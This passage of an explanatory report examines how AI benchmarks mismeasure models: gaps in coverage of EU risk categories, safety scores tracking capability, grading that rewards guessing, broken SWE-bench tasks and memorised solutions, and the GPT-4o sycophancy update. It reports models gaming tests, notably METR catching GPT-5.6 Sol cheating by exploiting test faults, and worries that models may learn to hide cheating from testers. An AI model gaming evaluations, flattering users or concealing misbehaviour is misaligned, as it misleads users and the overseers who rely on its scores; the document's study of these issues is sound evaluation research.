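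Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the phenomenon they want to measure, measure nothing else, choose representative questions, and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They should also check whether the questions have leaked into training data, use statistics to compare models, study the mistakes models make, and justify the claim that the test measures what it is supposed to. The first recommendation deals most directly with omission, because it includes listing the aspects left out and scoring each part of a composite ability separately.

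Two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers for the audit agreed only moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The audit also missed benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference. And it recorded what papers reported, but a test can be sound even if its makers never argued for it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes too far when it cites the audit to support its view that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". Bean and colleagues themselves judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics, although its makers did not analyse errors and kept no questions secret.

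### Questions mapped to the EU's list of risks

A benchmark can follow all eight recommendations and still test something that few people worry about. In *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), Matteo Prandi and colleagues used the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a checklist to find which behaviours the best-known question sets cover. The Code is voluntary, but a developer who follows it is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the AI Act, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. The Code names four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

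Prandi and colleagues used the Code's more detailed list of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities (things a model tends to do). Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand, and three language models then labelled the same sample. The researchers chose the model that agreed best with the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its agreement was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It then labelled all 194,955 questions in six benchmarks. A question could have several labels.

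| Behaviour in the Code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive cyber abilities | 31 |
| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Doing AI research | 0 |

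If all six benchmarks count equally, an average of 61.6% of the questions bear on hallucination and 31.2% on reliability. This coverage is shallower than the figures suggest. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a huge set of multiple-choice exam questions, where any wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. Picking the wrong date for a treaty therefore counts, though it is quite different from inventing a court case. MMLU also supplies nearly all of the roughly 800 questions on misalignment. These mostly test knowledge of ethical theories, so a model could answer them perfectly and still ignore what its user wanted.

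The totals for the four risks also need careful interpretation. The researchers count 88.2% of the questions as bearing on harmful manipulation, but only because they treat hallucination and bias as parts of it. Questions directly about manipulating or deceiving people make up 0.3% of the collection. The researchers count 844 questions on loss of control, but all but 31 of these are about misalignment.

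The zeros are probably right, because an exam question probably can't show whether an AI agent would switch off the software that monitors it. However, the check on the automated labels can't confirm the zeros. If no question in the collection concerns evading oversight, the experts' sample contained no examples to test the labelling model on.

The audit's main limit is its choice of benchmarks. Of the six, only Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, is recent. Prandi and colleagues chose the six because developers often cite them in public reports. They left out coding tests and the risk evaluations that developers run themselves or commission from outside specialists, often in confidence. The audit therefore shows that a reader who relied on the most familiar scores in 2025 would have learned nothing about self-replication, but not that nobody was testing for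 it.

### What newer tests have added

Public benchmarks now test self-replication. *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides the ability into four parts: getting resources such as money and computing power, copying out the files that make up the model, installing them on another machine, and staying there for a long time. Five leading models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that these models posed no credible threat of replicating but were improving quickly. *SOCK* (2025) has five tasks, which a model carries out through a computer's command line.

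Governments have also begun to publish results. UK AISI's first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, draws on two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025). The overview reports that several of the abilities needed for self-replication are improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments. UK AISI also tests models on simplified AI research, another of the three zeros. In 2026 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on cyber offence and found that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can complete alone has been doubling every few months. In May 2026 it published a report on how well human oversight of AI will hold up as models improve.

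*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, September 2026) is the closest thing to a public scoreboard for the Code's four risks. The researchers sorted 19 existing benchmarks under those risks and tested 18 models on 1,188 items. Because models may have memorised published questions, they reworded each one and also placed it in an invented workplace scenario with documents and a conversation history. When they counted only a model's worst response to each item, scores fell by 14 to 37 points. A model that refuses a dangerous request in one wording may agree to it in another, and averaging the scores hides this.

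Emmerson and colleagues say that coverage is still uneven across the risks. They used two language models to grade answers that had no fixed key. Of the 12,039 responses that both models graded, 6,605 concerned manipulation and only 550 concerned loss of control. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists loss-of-control risk assessment as a separate research priority. Tests have begun to cover risks that previously had none, but most are small or simplified, and a buyer is much less likely to come across them than an MMLU score.

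### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A benchmark with "safety" in its description may largely measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Safetywashing*. They used principal component analysis, the method behind Jackson's index of pupils' behaviour, to combine the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks into one capability score per model. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the benchmark scores. They then compared the models' capability ranks with their ranks on several safety benchmarks, all scored so that higher means safer. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

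| Benchmark | What earns a good score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Deciding alike for different groups of people | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round refusals | −0.31 |
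| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA behaved like two more ability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied closely tracked capability or the computing power used in training. A company could therefore train a larger model in the usual way and advertise the higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

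A high correlation with ability scores doesn't prove that a benchmark is faulty. A model has to know the truth to tell it, so truthfulness may really improve as models learn more. But such a benchmark adds little to the ability scores, and the problem it measures may shrink without special effort. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, since random scores would also have one.

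The negative correlations are more worrying for a buyer. The more capable models in this study were generally more sycophantic, so anyone who chose by ability scores alone would have tended to pick a sycophantic model. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to correlate with capability while tests of behaviour may not, but they advise measuring the correlation every time instead of relying on this distinction.

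Later evidence partly supports it. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and judges whether each record is safe or unsafe. Accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with MMLU scores. On tests of the models' own conduct, however, a combined score for general knowledge correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and at 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When the researchers roughly doubled the number of models, these figures changed to −0.16 and 0.34, although the changes could have been due to chance. Such correlations evidently depend a good deal on which models are in the sample, and this also applies to Ren and colleagues' 26 models.

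The safety benchmarks also produced conflicting rankings. Of the 18 models that completed three of them, the small Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, and last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. This may be partly because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can earn points on harmful tasks that it attempts but can't complete.

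### Why coverage leans towards easy questions

Exam questions are easy to turn into a benchmark because they already exist and come with an answer key, and a program can mark thousands of them in minutes. In Bean and colleagues' audit, 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from earlier ones, and 81.3% scored at least some answers by checking for an exact match. To test self-replication, by contrast, researchers have to build a sealed network with imitation cloud providers and bank accounts, run the model for hours, and work out from the logs what it did. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, an article for general readers by Bean and three co-authors, describes representative testing as usually a trade-off between completeness and cost.

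Test makers also favour questions with clear answers. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only known types of risk, mostly with prompts written in advance and suited to easy measurement. Only two tested for behaviour that nobody had foreseen. Pass or fail rates were the main or only measure in 79%, so a rude remark and instructions for a weapon might each count as one failure. Test makers have to know what a failure looks like before they can write a question with a definite right answer. This probably explains much of why they focus on hallucination and bias, which anyone could see in early chatbots, and neglect self-replication, which those chatbots were not capable of.

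Academic publishing adds to the imbalance. Reviewers easily understand a record score on a famous benchmark, while a new test of an unfamiliar behaviour has no earlier score to beat. In 1995 the computer scientist Lorenza Saitta complained that benchmarks let people publish "dull papers" about tiny improvements. Raji and colleagues point out that a popular test can also narrow research. In the 1960s, the AI community's interest in chess led it to concentrate on searching through possible moves and give less attention to other problems and methods.

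Ren and colleagues add two motives specific to safety. Companies under public pressure like to report safety metrics that are improving anyway, and researchers may describe ordinary work on ability as safety research to win grants. Both are plausible, but the study measured correlations between scores, not motives, so it doesn't show how common either is.

### The defence of narrow tests

A benchmark doesn't have to cover everything. BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, supplied 96.4% of the bias questions in Bench-2-CoP and none on cyberattacks, and it would be unreasonable to fault it for that. Raji and colleagues want benchmarks for concrete, limited tasks, and object to calling such tests general. Wang and colleagues reason similarly that their four agent benchmarks measure different things, so disagreement among them doesn't make any of them invalid. It would be a mistake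 to report any one of them as the overall safety score.

This defence is good as long as the claim stays narrow, but benchmark makers can't ensure that. One part of BBQ uses ambiguous passages, where a biased model may fill the gap with a stereotype. Another part supplies the missing information and serves as a reading-comprehension check for comparison. Scores on this second part correlated with capability at 0.77. BBQ's makers were clear about its purpose, yet Ren and colleagues report that prominent developers, including Google DeepMind, have presented it as a safety measure.

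Only 34% of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed specified which risks they left out, so benchmark makers could state the limits more often. But readers may not understand those limits even when they are stated. Emmerson and colleagues tried hard to make their dashboard's limits visible, yet of the 21 volunteers who explored it, 20 reported that they understood what the displayed score represented and only 10 reported that they understood what it did not represent. The group was small and rated its own understanding.

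The defence also works better for one benchmark than for a collection. Each of the six sets in Bench-2-CoP can support an accurate, modest claim, and a developer who reports all six will look thorough. But none of those claims covers whether the model would evade human oversight, and no single benchmark maker is at fault for the gap. An assessor can find the gap only by first listing the behaviours that matter and then looking for a test of each.

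## How scoring rules can mark good behaviour down

Even an assessor with a test for every behaviour that matters has to check how each test awards points. Some scoring rules give a lower mark for doing the right thing, much as the ceiling of New York's state test lowered Carolyn Abbott's score. The best-documented case in AI is the lower mark that models get for admitting they don't know something.

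### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks use binary grading, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Abstaining, or declining to answer, earns the same as an error. Suppose a question asks for the birthday of an obscure chemist. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing earns 1/365 of a point on average with no risk of losing any, while abstaining earns nothing. On a multiple-choice exam with four options, a model that knows nothing would score 25% on average by guessing, but 0% if it honestly said it didn't know.

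Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under binary grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. They use this to explain why models still hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

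Kalai and colleagues attribute wrong answers partly to grading and partly to how language models are first trained. A model first learns to predict text, and some facts appear in that text only once, with no pattern that would help the model work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. Later training can teach it to abstain, but then it loses points on the benchmarks that developers report.

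Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks, including SWE-bench (a programming test) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. But its instructions set a score of 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with problems such as factual errors, so an honest "I don't know" could score below a hallucination.

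In April 2026 the same four researchers published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature*. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined to answer the remaining 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini therefore scores higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess every time, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's lead didn't come from greater factual knowledge.

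This is strong evidence that accuracy favours the model that guesses more, but weaker evidence that benchmarks keep models guessing. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its caution, and according to the *Nature* paper, hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, while accuracy was the usual headline figure. Developers can evidently resist the incentive, but doing so makes their models look worse on leaderboards.

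### Charging for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for errors and to say so in the question. The tester picks a confidence threshold $t$ and tells the model to answer only if it is more than that confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score for answering is

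$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is above zero exactly when the model's confidence $p$ is greater than the threshold $t$. At a threshold of 0.75, for example, the penalty for an error is 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. At 70% it can expect 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so it should abstain.

Suppose model A answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right. Model B answers 70, gets 58 right and abstains on the other 30. A makes 40 errors and B makes 12.

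| Threshold | Cost of an error | Model A | Model B | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 0 | 60 | 58 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 46 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 22 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | −50 | 0 |

A gave two more correct answers than B but made 28 more errors, so B scores higher once the penalty for an error exceeds 1/14 of a point, which corresponds to a threshold of about 7%. A ranks first only when errors carry no penalty, as in binary grading, or a very small one.

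The idea is old. India's engineering entrance exam deducts marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, and the instructions tell candidates so. AI researchers had also used penalties, but mostly without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the question because the right level of caution depends on the use. For example, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the safe load of a lift. If the threshold is secret, a cautious model will score higher under one penalty and a model more willing to guess will score higher under another. A model that knows the threshold can adjust how cautious it is.

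"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes changing the main benchmarks instead of adding more hallucination tests. A separate test works for a habit such as opening every reply with "Certainly", because removing it doesn't lower a model's scores elsewhere. But a model taught to abstain when it is unsure gains points on one hallucination test and loses them on almost every other benchmark.

The *Nature* paper shows how scoring can affect a developer's decisions by testing a simple fix for hallucination. The model answers each question twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. With this fix, four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) all made fewer errors on SimpleQA, but all lost accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the fix. When 1 point is deducted for each error, the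 fix raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 28 per 100 questions, and the other three models' scores rose too.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Telling a model about the penalty helps only if the model changes when it answers. Without the two-answer fix, GPT-5 scored 5 points per 100 questions when it lost a point for each error but wasn't told the rule, and 18 when the question included the rule. All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

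Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested smaller models more closely, using 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the rule stated at a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on an average of 20% of short factual questions. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" to the prompt, abstention rose to 91%.

A tester who saw only that jump could wrongly conclude that the models had started to follow the rule. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should make a model more cautious, but it lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it. Some versions also declined a question at a low threshold and then answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence stayed the same. This affected up to 40% of the questions for one version, and 13.5% on average.

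Poor self-knowledge doesn't fully explain the failure. In another test, Moon told the models how likely their own answer was to be correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers, and the threshold still barely affected their choices. Training helped only partly. Moon trained one model on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at 0.3. It should have answered more often at 0.3 than at 0.5, but it answered 17% of the questions at 0.3 and 31% at 0.5. At 0.75 it answered only 1%, but this rose to more than 93% when Moon also asked it to keep replies to a few words.

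The models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the leading ones. The results do show that a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model follows the rule. Moon recommends that testers also report whether the model's decisions change with the threshold and which questions it chooses to answer.

### Benchmarks that count errors

Some current evaluations do count errors against a model. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score", which gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. According to the *Nature* paper, this is better than binary grading, but it fixes the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, which is too low for some uses and too high for others.

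AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures hallucination rate as well as accuracy. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. The website Live in the Future lists GPT-5.5 with 57% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 86%, so it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and declined only about 6%. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36%.

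SimpleQA's grader separates wrong answers from missing ones, but people often quote only the accuracy, which is not what the test's makers intended. Humanity's Last Exam reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, which is useful but can't replace counting errors. A model that answered every question wrongly with a stated confidence of 0% would be perfectly calibrated, but a user who ignored the warnings would still get only false answers.

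### The worry about excessive abstention

A penalty for wrong answers can make a useless model look good. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything scores zero. That is higher than the scores of both A and B at a threshold of 0.9, and higher than four leading models scored at penalties of 3 and 9 points. A phone company that chose an assistant by this score could get one that avoids false promises about refunds only by saying nothing about them.

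But the rule also penalises unnecessary caution. At a threshold of 0.75, a model that is 90% sure and abstains gives up an expected 0.6 points. Abstaining on everything scores zero, which is low for a model that knows a lot. If A could tell which 60 of its answers were correct and abstain on the rest, it would score 60 at any penalty. Abstaining on everything is the best policy only for a model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones well enough for the stakes, and a user with those stakes probably shouldn't rely on such a model. The four leading models scored below zero at a penalty of 3, which means that more than a quarter of the answers they gave were wrong, although the question included an instruction to answer only if they were more than 75% sure.

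Some evidence also suggests that models can make fewer errors without answering fewer questions. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate "selector" to judge the answers of Qwen3-14B, an open model, and release only those likely enough to be correct. They compared it with a simpler filter based on the model's own estimate of whether it was right. On a set of trivia questions, the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, which the selector had not been trained on, it beat the filter but still did worse than abstaining every time.

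Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found internal signs in ten models that a question was unanswerable, even when the model went on to answer it. A small program trained to read these signs chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did, and cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. It therefore seems that better methods can reduce excessive abstention, though the trouble with unfamiliar questions shows that nobody has solved the problem.

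Stating a penalty in a test doesn't settle how a model should behave when no penalty is stated. Customers don't include a confidence threshold in their messages, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that follows the rule in a test may go back to guessing in ordinary use. Somebody still has to decide how many unanswered questions are as bad as one false answer. Testers can at least report correct answers, errors and abstentions separately, which takes no extra work and lets buyers apply their own penalty.

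### Correct code that fails the test

A model can also lose points for a correct answer if the marking program checks for something else. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real bug reports and requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code, and writes a change. A program then runs tests that the model can't see, and the change must pass all of them. Some check that it fixes the problem, and others check that it breaks nothing else.

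Engineers on the original projects wrote many of these tests to check one particular fix, which may not be the only good one. OpenAI knew of the problem and in 2024 had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers per task. They kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified, and AI developers soon reported scores on it with almost every major release.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting those scores. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One task was to make a diagram tool read the type labels in Python code. The hidden tests required a function named `get_annotation`,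 so a working solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. The original fix for one mathematical function had dealt with three bugs. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.

The 59.4% applies to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which were chosen because a strong model struggled with them, so it can't be extended to the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500, and OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. If nobody could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

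Some models did pass tasks that should have been nearly impossible, because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such tasks. One required an option, `edit_only`, that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the option from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out what they remembered. Each reproduced details of some tasks or their official solutions, sometimes word for word.

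The faulty tests distorted the rankings because they lowered some models' scores more than others. A model that works only from the description fails a task like `edit_only`, while a model that has memorised the project's history passes it. The tasks that top-ranked models have yet to solve are disproportionately faulty, so near the top of the table the benchmark increasingly favoured memory over skill.

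OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher judged 200 to be broken. Engineers also reviewed the 286 tasks, with five reviewing each task, and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

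OpenAI's own models compete on this benchmark, so a similar result from outside the company is useful. A commenter quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, on the forum LessWrong, audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. That range is lower than OpenAI's figure, but OpenAI's figure also includes tasks with tests that are too lenient. The engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. An incomplete fix can pass lenient tests, and even a complete fix may be unfit to use for reasons that no automatic test checks.

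The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At 80.3%, the top model failed only 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the agents and researcher considered broken. Lenient tests probably explain some of these passes, and copying or lucky guesses about hidden requirements may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models were taking solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

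### How to count a run in which the model cheated

In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, had to decide how to score such shortcuts. It measures a model's "time horizon" on more than 100 software tasks, which take people from a few minutes to about a day. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They differ only in how they treat runs in which METR caught the model cheating.

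| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR uses "cheating" to mean raising the score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. Its testers detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model they had evaluated with the same setup. How often a model cheats may also depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks.

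Suppose two models each attempt ten long tasks and can honestly solve four. On the remaining six, one model fails and admits it, while the other cheats. If cheating counts as success, the honest model scores 40% and the cheating model scores 100%. Leaving out the cheating runs gives the same scores, even though it looks neutral, because the cheating model then has four successes in four attempts while the honest model keeps its six failures. This is probably part of why METR's middle estimate is six times its lowest one. Leaving runs out also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

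METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which gives both models 40%. By that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The rule is the most sensible of the three, but the resulting figure of 11.3 hours could be too low, because the model might have been able to solve honestly some of the tasks it cheated on, or too high, because any cheating that METR missed counts as success. METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark results from OpenAI and the general trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

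Even the standard rule does not reward honesty. A model that reports that it cannot do a task gets zero, and so does a model that METR catches cheating. If there is any chance that cheating will go undetected, it has the higher expected score, for the same reason that guessing has a higher expected score than answering "I don't know" under binary grading. A tester could deduct points for cheating, as Kalai and colleagues would for errors, but well-hidden cheating is much harder to detect than a factual error such as a wrong date.

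A model trained under such a penalty might learn to hide its cheating instead of giving it up. METR is somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR also supports OpenAI's decision not to train the model's written reasoning to look good, because such training would pressure the model to conceal its intentions. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.) If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A low cheating rate is therefore hard to interpret without access to the developer's internal systems, which outside testers rarely get before a release.

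## Effects on users that testing the model alone does not show

Testers can catch a wrong date or a faked solution by grading a model's work on a set task. The grade doesn't show how the model affects its users, such as whether a patient ends up knowing what is wrong with them or whether a pupil can solve the next problem alone. In several recent cases, models did well on the usual tests while users came away misled or less able to manage on their own.

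### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing it. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered or agreed with users at the expense of the truth or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled users' anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

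OpenAI had tested the update with offline evaluations, which run on fixed sets of prompts without real users. These covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users but included questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, a step the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and how people used the product. The offline results were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version.

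Approval ratings are a poor check on sycophancy because people often enjoy being agreed with. Users also give these ratings before they see the consequences of a reply. If a phone company's assistant falsely promises a refund by Friday, the customer rates the reply before finding out that the promise is false.

The update also brought these ratings into training, by adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses to the several reward signals that OpenAI uses in reinforcement learning. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI then judged the model in the A/B test partly by the same kind of rating that the training had raised, so the test was hardly an independent check. In Carrell and West's study of calculus professors, exam results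 and student ratings similarly agreed with each other, but neither measured later learning.

*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Users who click a thumbs-up button are always rating answers to their own prompts. Someone with no stake in a business plan would find it easier to prefer the reply that points out its flaws.

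Some of the expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company was researching emotional reliance, but none of its checks before release tracked sycophancy. The decision-makers therefore had to weigh a vague unease against many favourable numbers. They relied on the numbers, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

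Lambert finds the decision easy to understand. AI researchers are good at raising scores, and a company with perhaps hundreds of signals to check can easily come to think that they cover everything. This was a mild case of the McNamara fallacy. OpenAI had no metric for sycophancy, so it gave the problem little weight in the decision, even though nobody there denied that it mattered and the company's published rules for its models already discouraged it. Some people in Lambert's circles believe that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose, but Lambert blames a training and evaluation error. OpenAI has described its tests without publishing the scores, so outsiders can't check how good the results were.

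A test requiring far fewer resources could probably have caught at least part of the problem. A tester can ask a question once neutrally and once with the user's mistaken opinion attached, and count how often the answer changes. Researchers had such tests by 2024, when Ren and colleagues included one in their study of safety benchmarks. This kind of test would not have caught a model that encourages an impulsive decision, because there is no wrong answer to count. To catch that, the testers could have written a few dozen conversations in which a user announces a rash plan and had people grade the replies.

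After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised to treat behavioural faults such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. This promise is probably more important than the new evaluations, since nobody may have written a test for the next such fault. It is also harder to keep, because OpenAI will have to hold back products that users appear to like.

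### Medical advice that people could not use

In a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 members of the public to work out what was wrong in a set of medical scenarios. Language models working alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios. People using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). The people using the models did no better than a comparison group who used whatever sources they liked.

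Bean's team read 30 of the conversations closely. Nature Asia (2026) reports that participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading information. A benchmark question usually contains every fact needed to answer it, because a doctor or an examiner wrote it. Such questions don't test how well a model draws out what a patient hasn't mentioned, or whether the patient can then understand and use the reply.

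Doctors do the first part of this by taking a history, which accounts for much of their success. In a 1975 study cited by Hua and colleagues, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one for 66 of 80 new patients.

A reply can also be hard to use even when it contains the right advice. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of the advice models give patients about how soon to seek care, includes a reply to "I feel dizzy". The reply contains self-care advice, a warning about when to get urgent help and a request for more information. A grader looking for the warning would find it, but a dizzy person might stop reading after the self-care advice.

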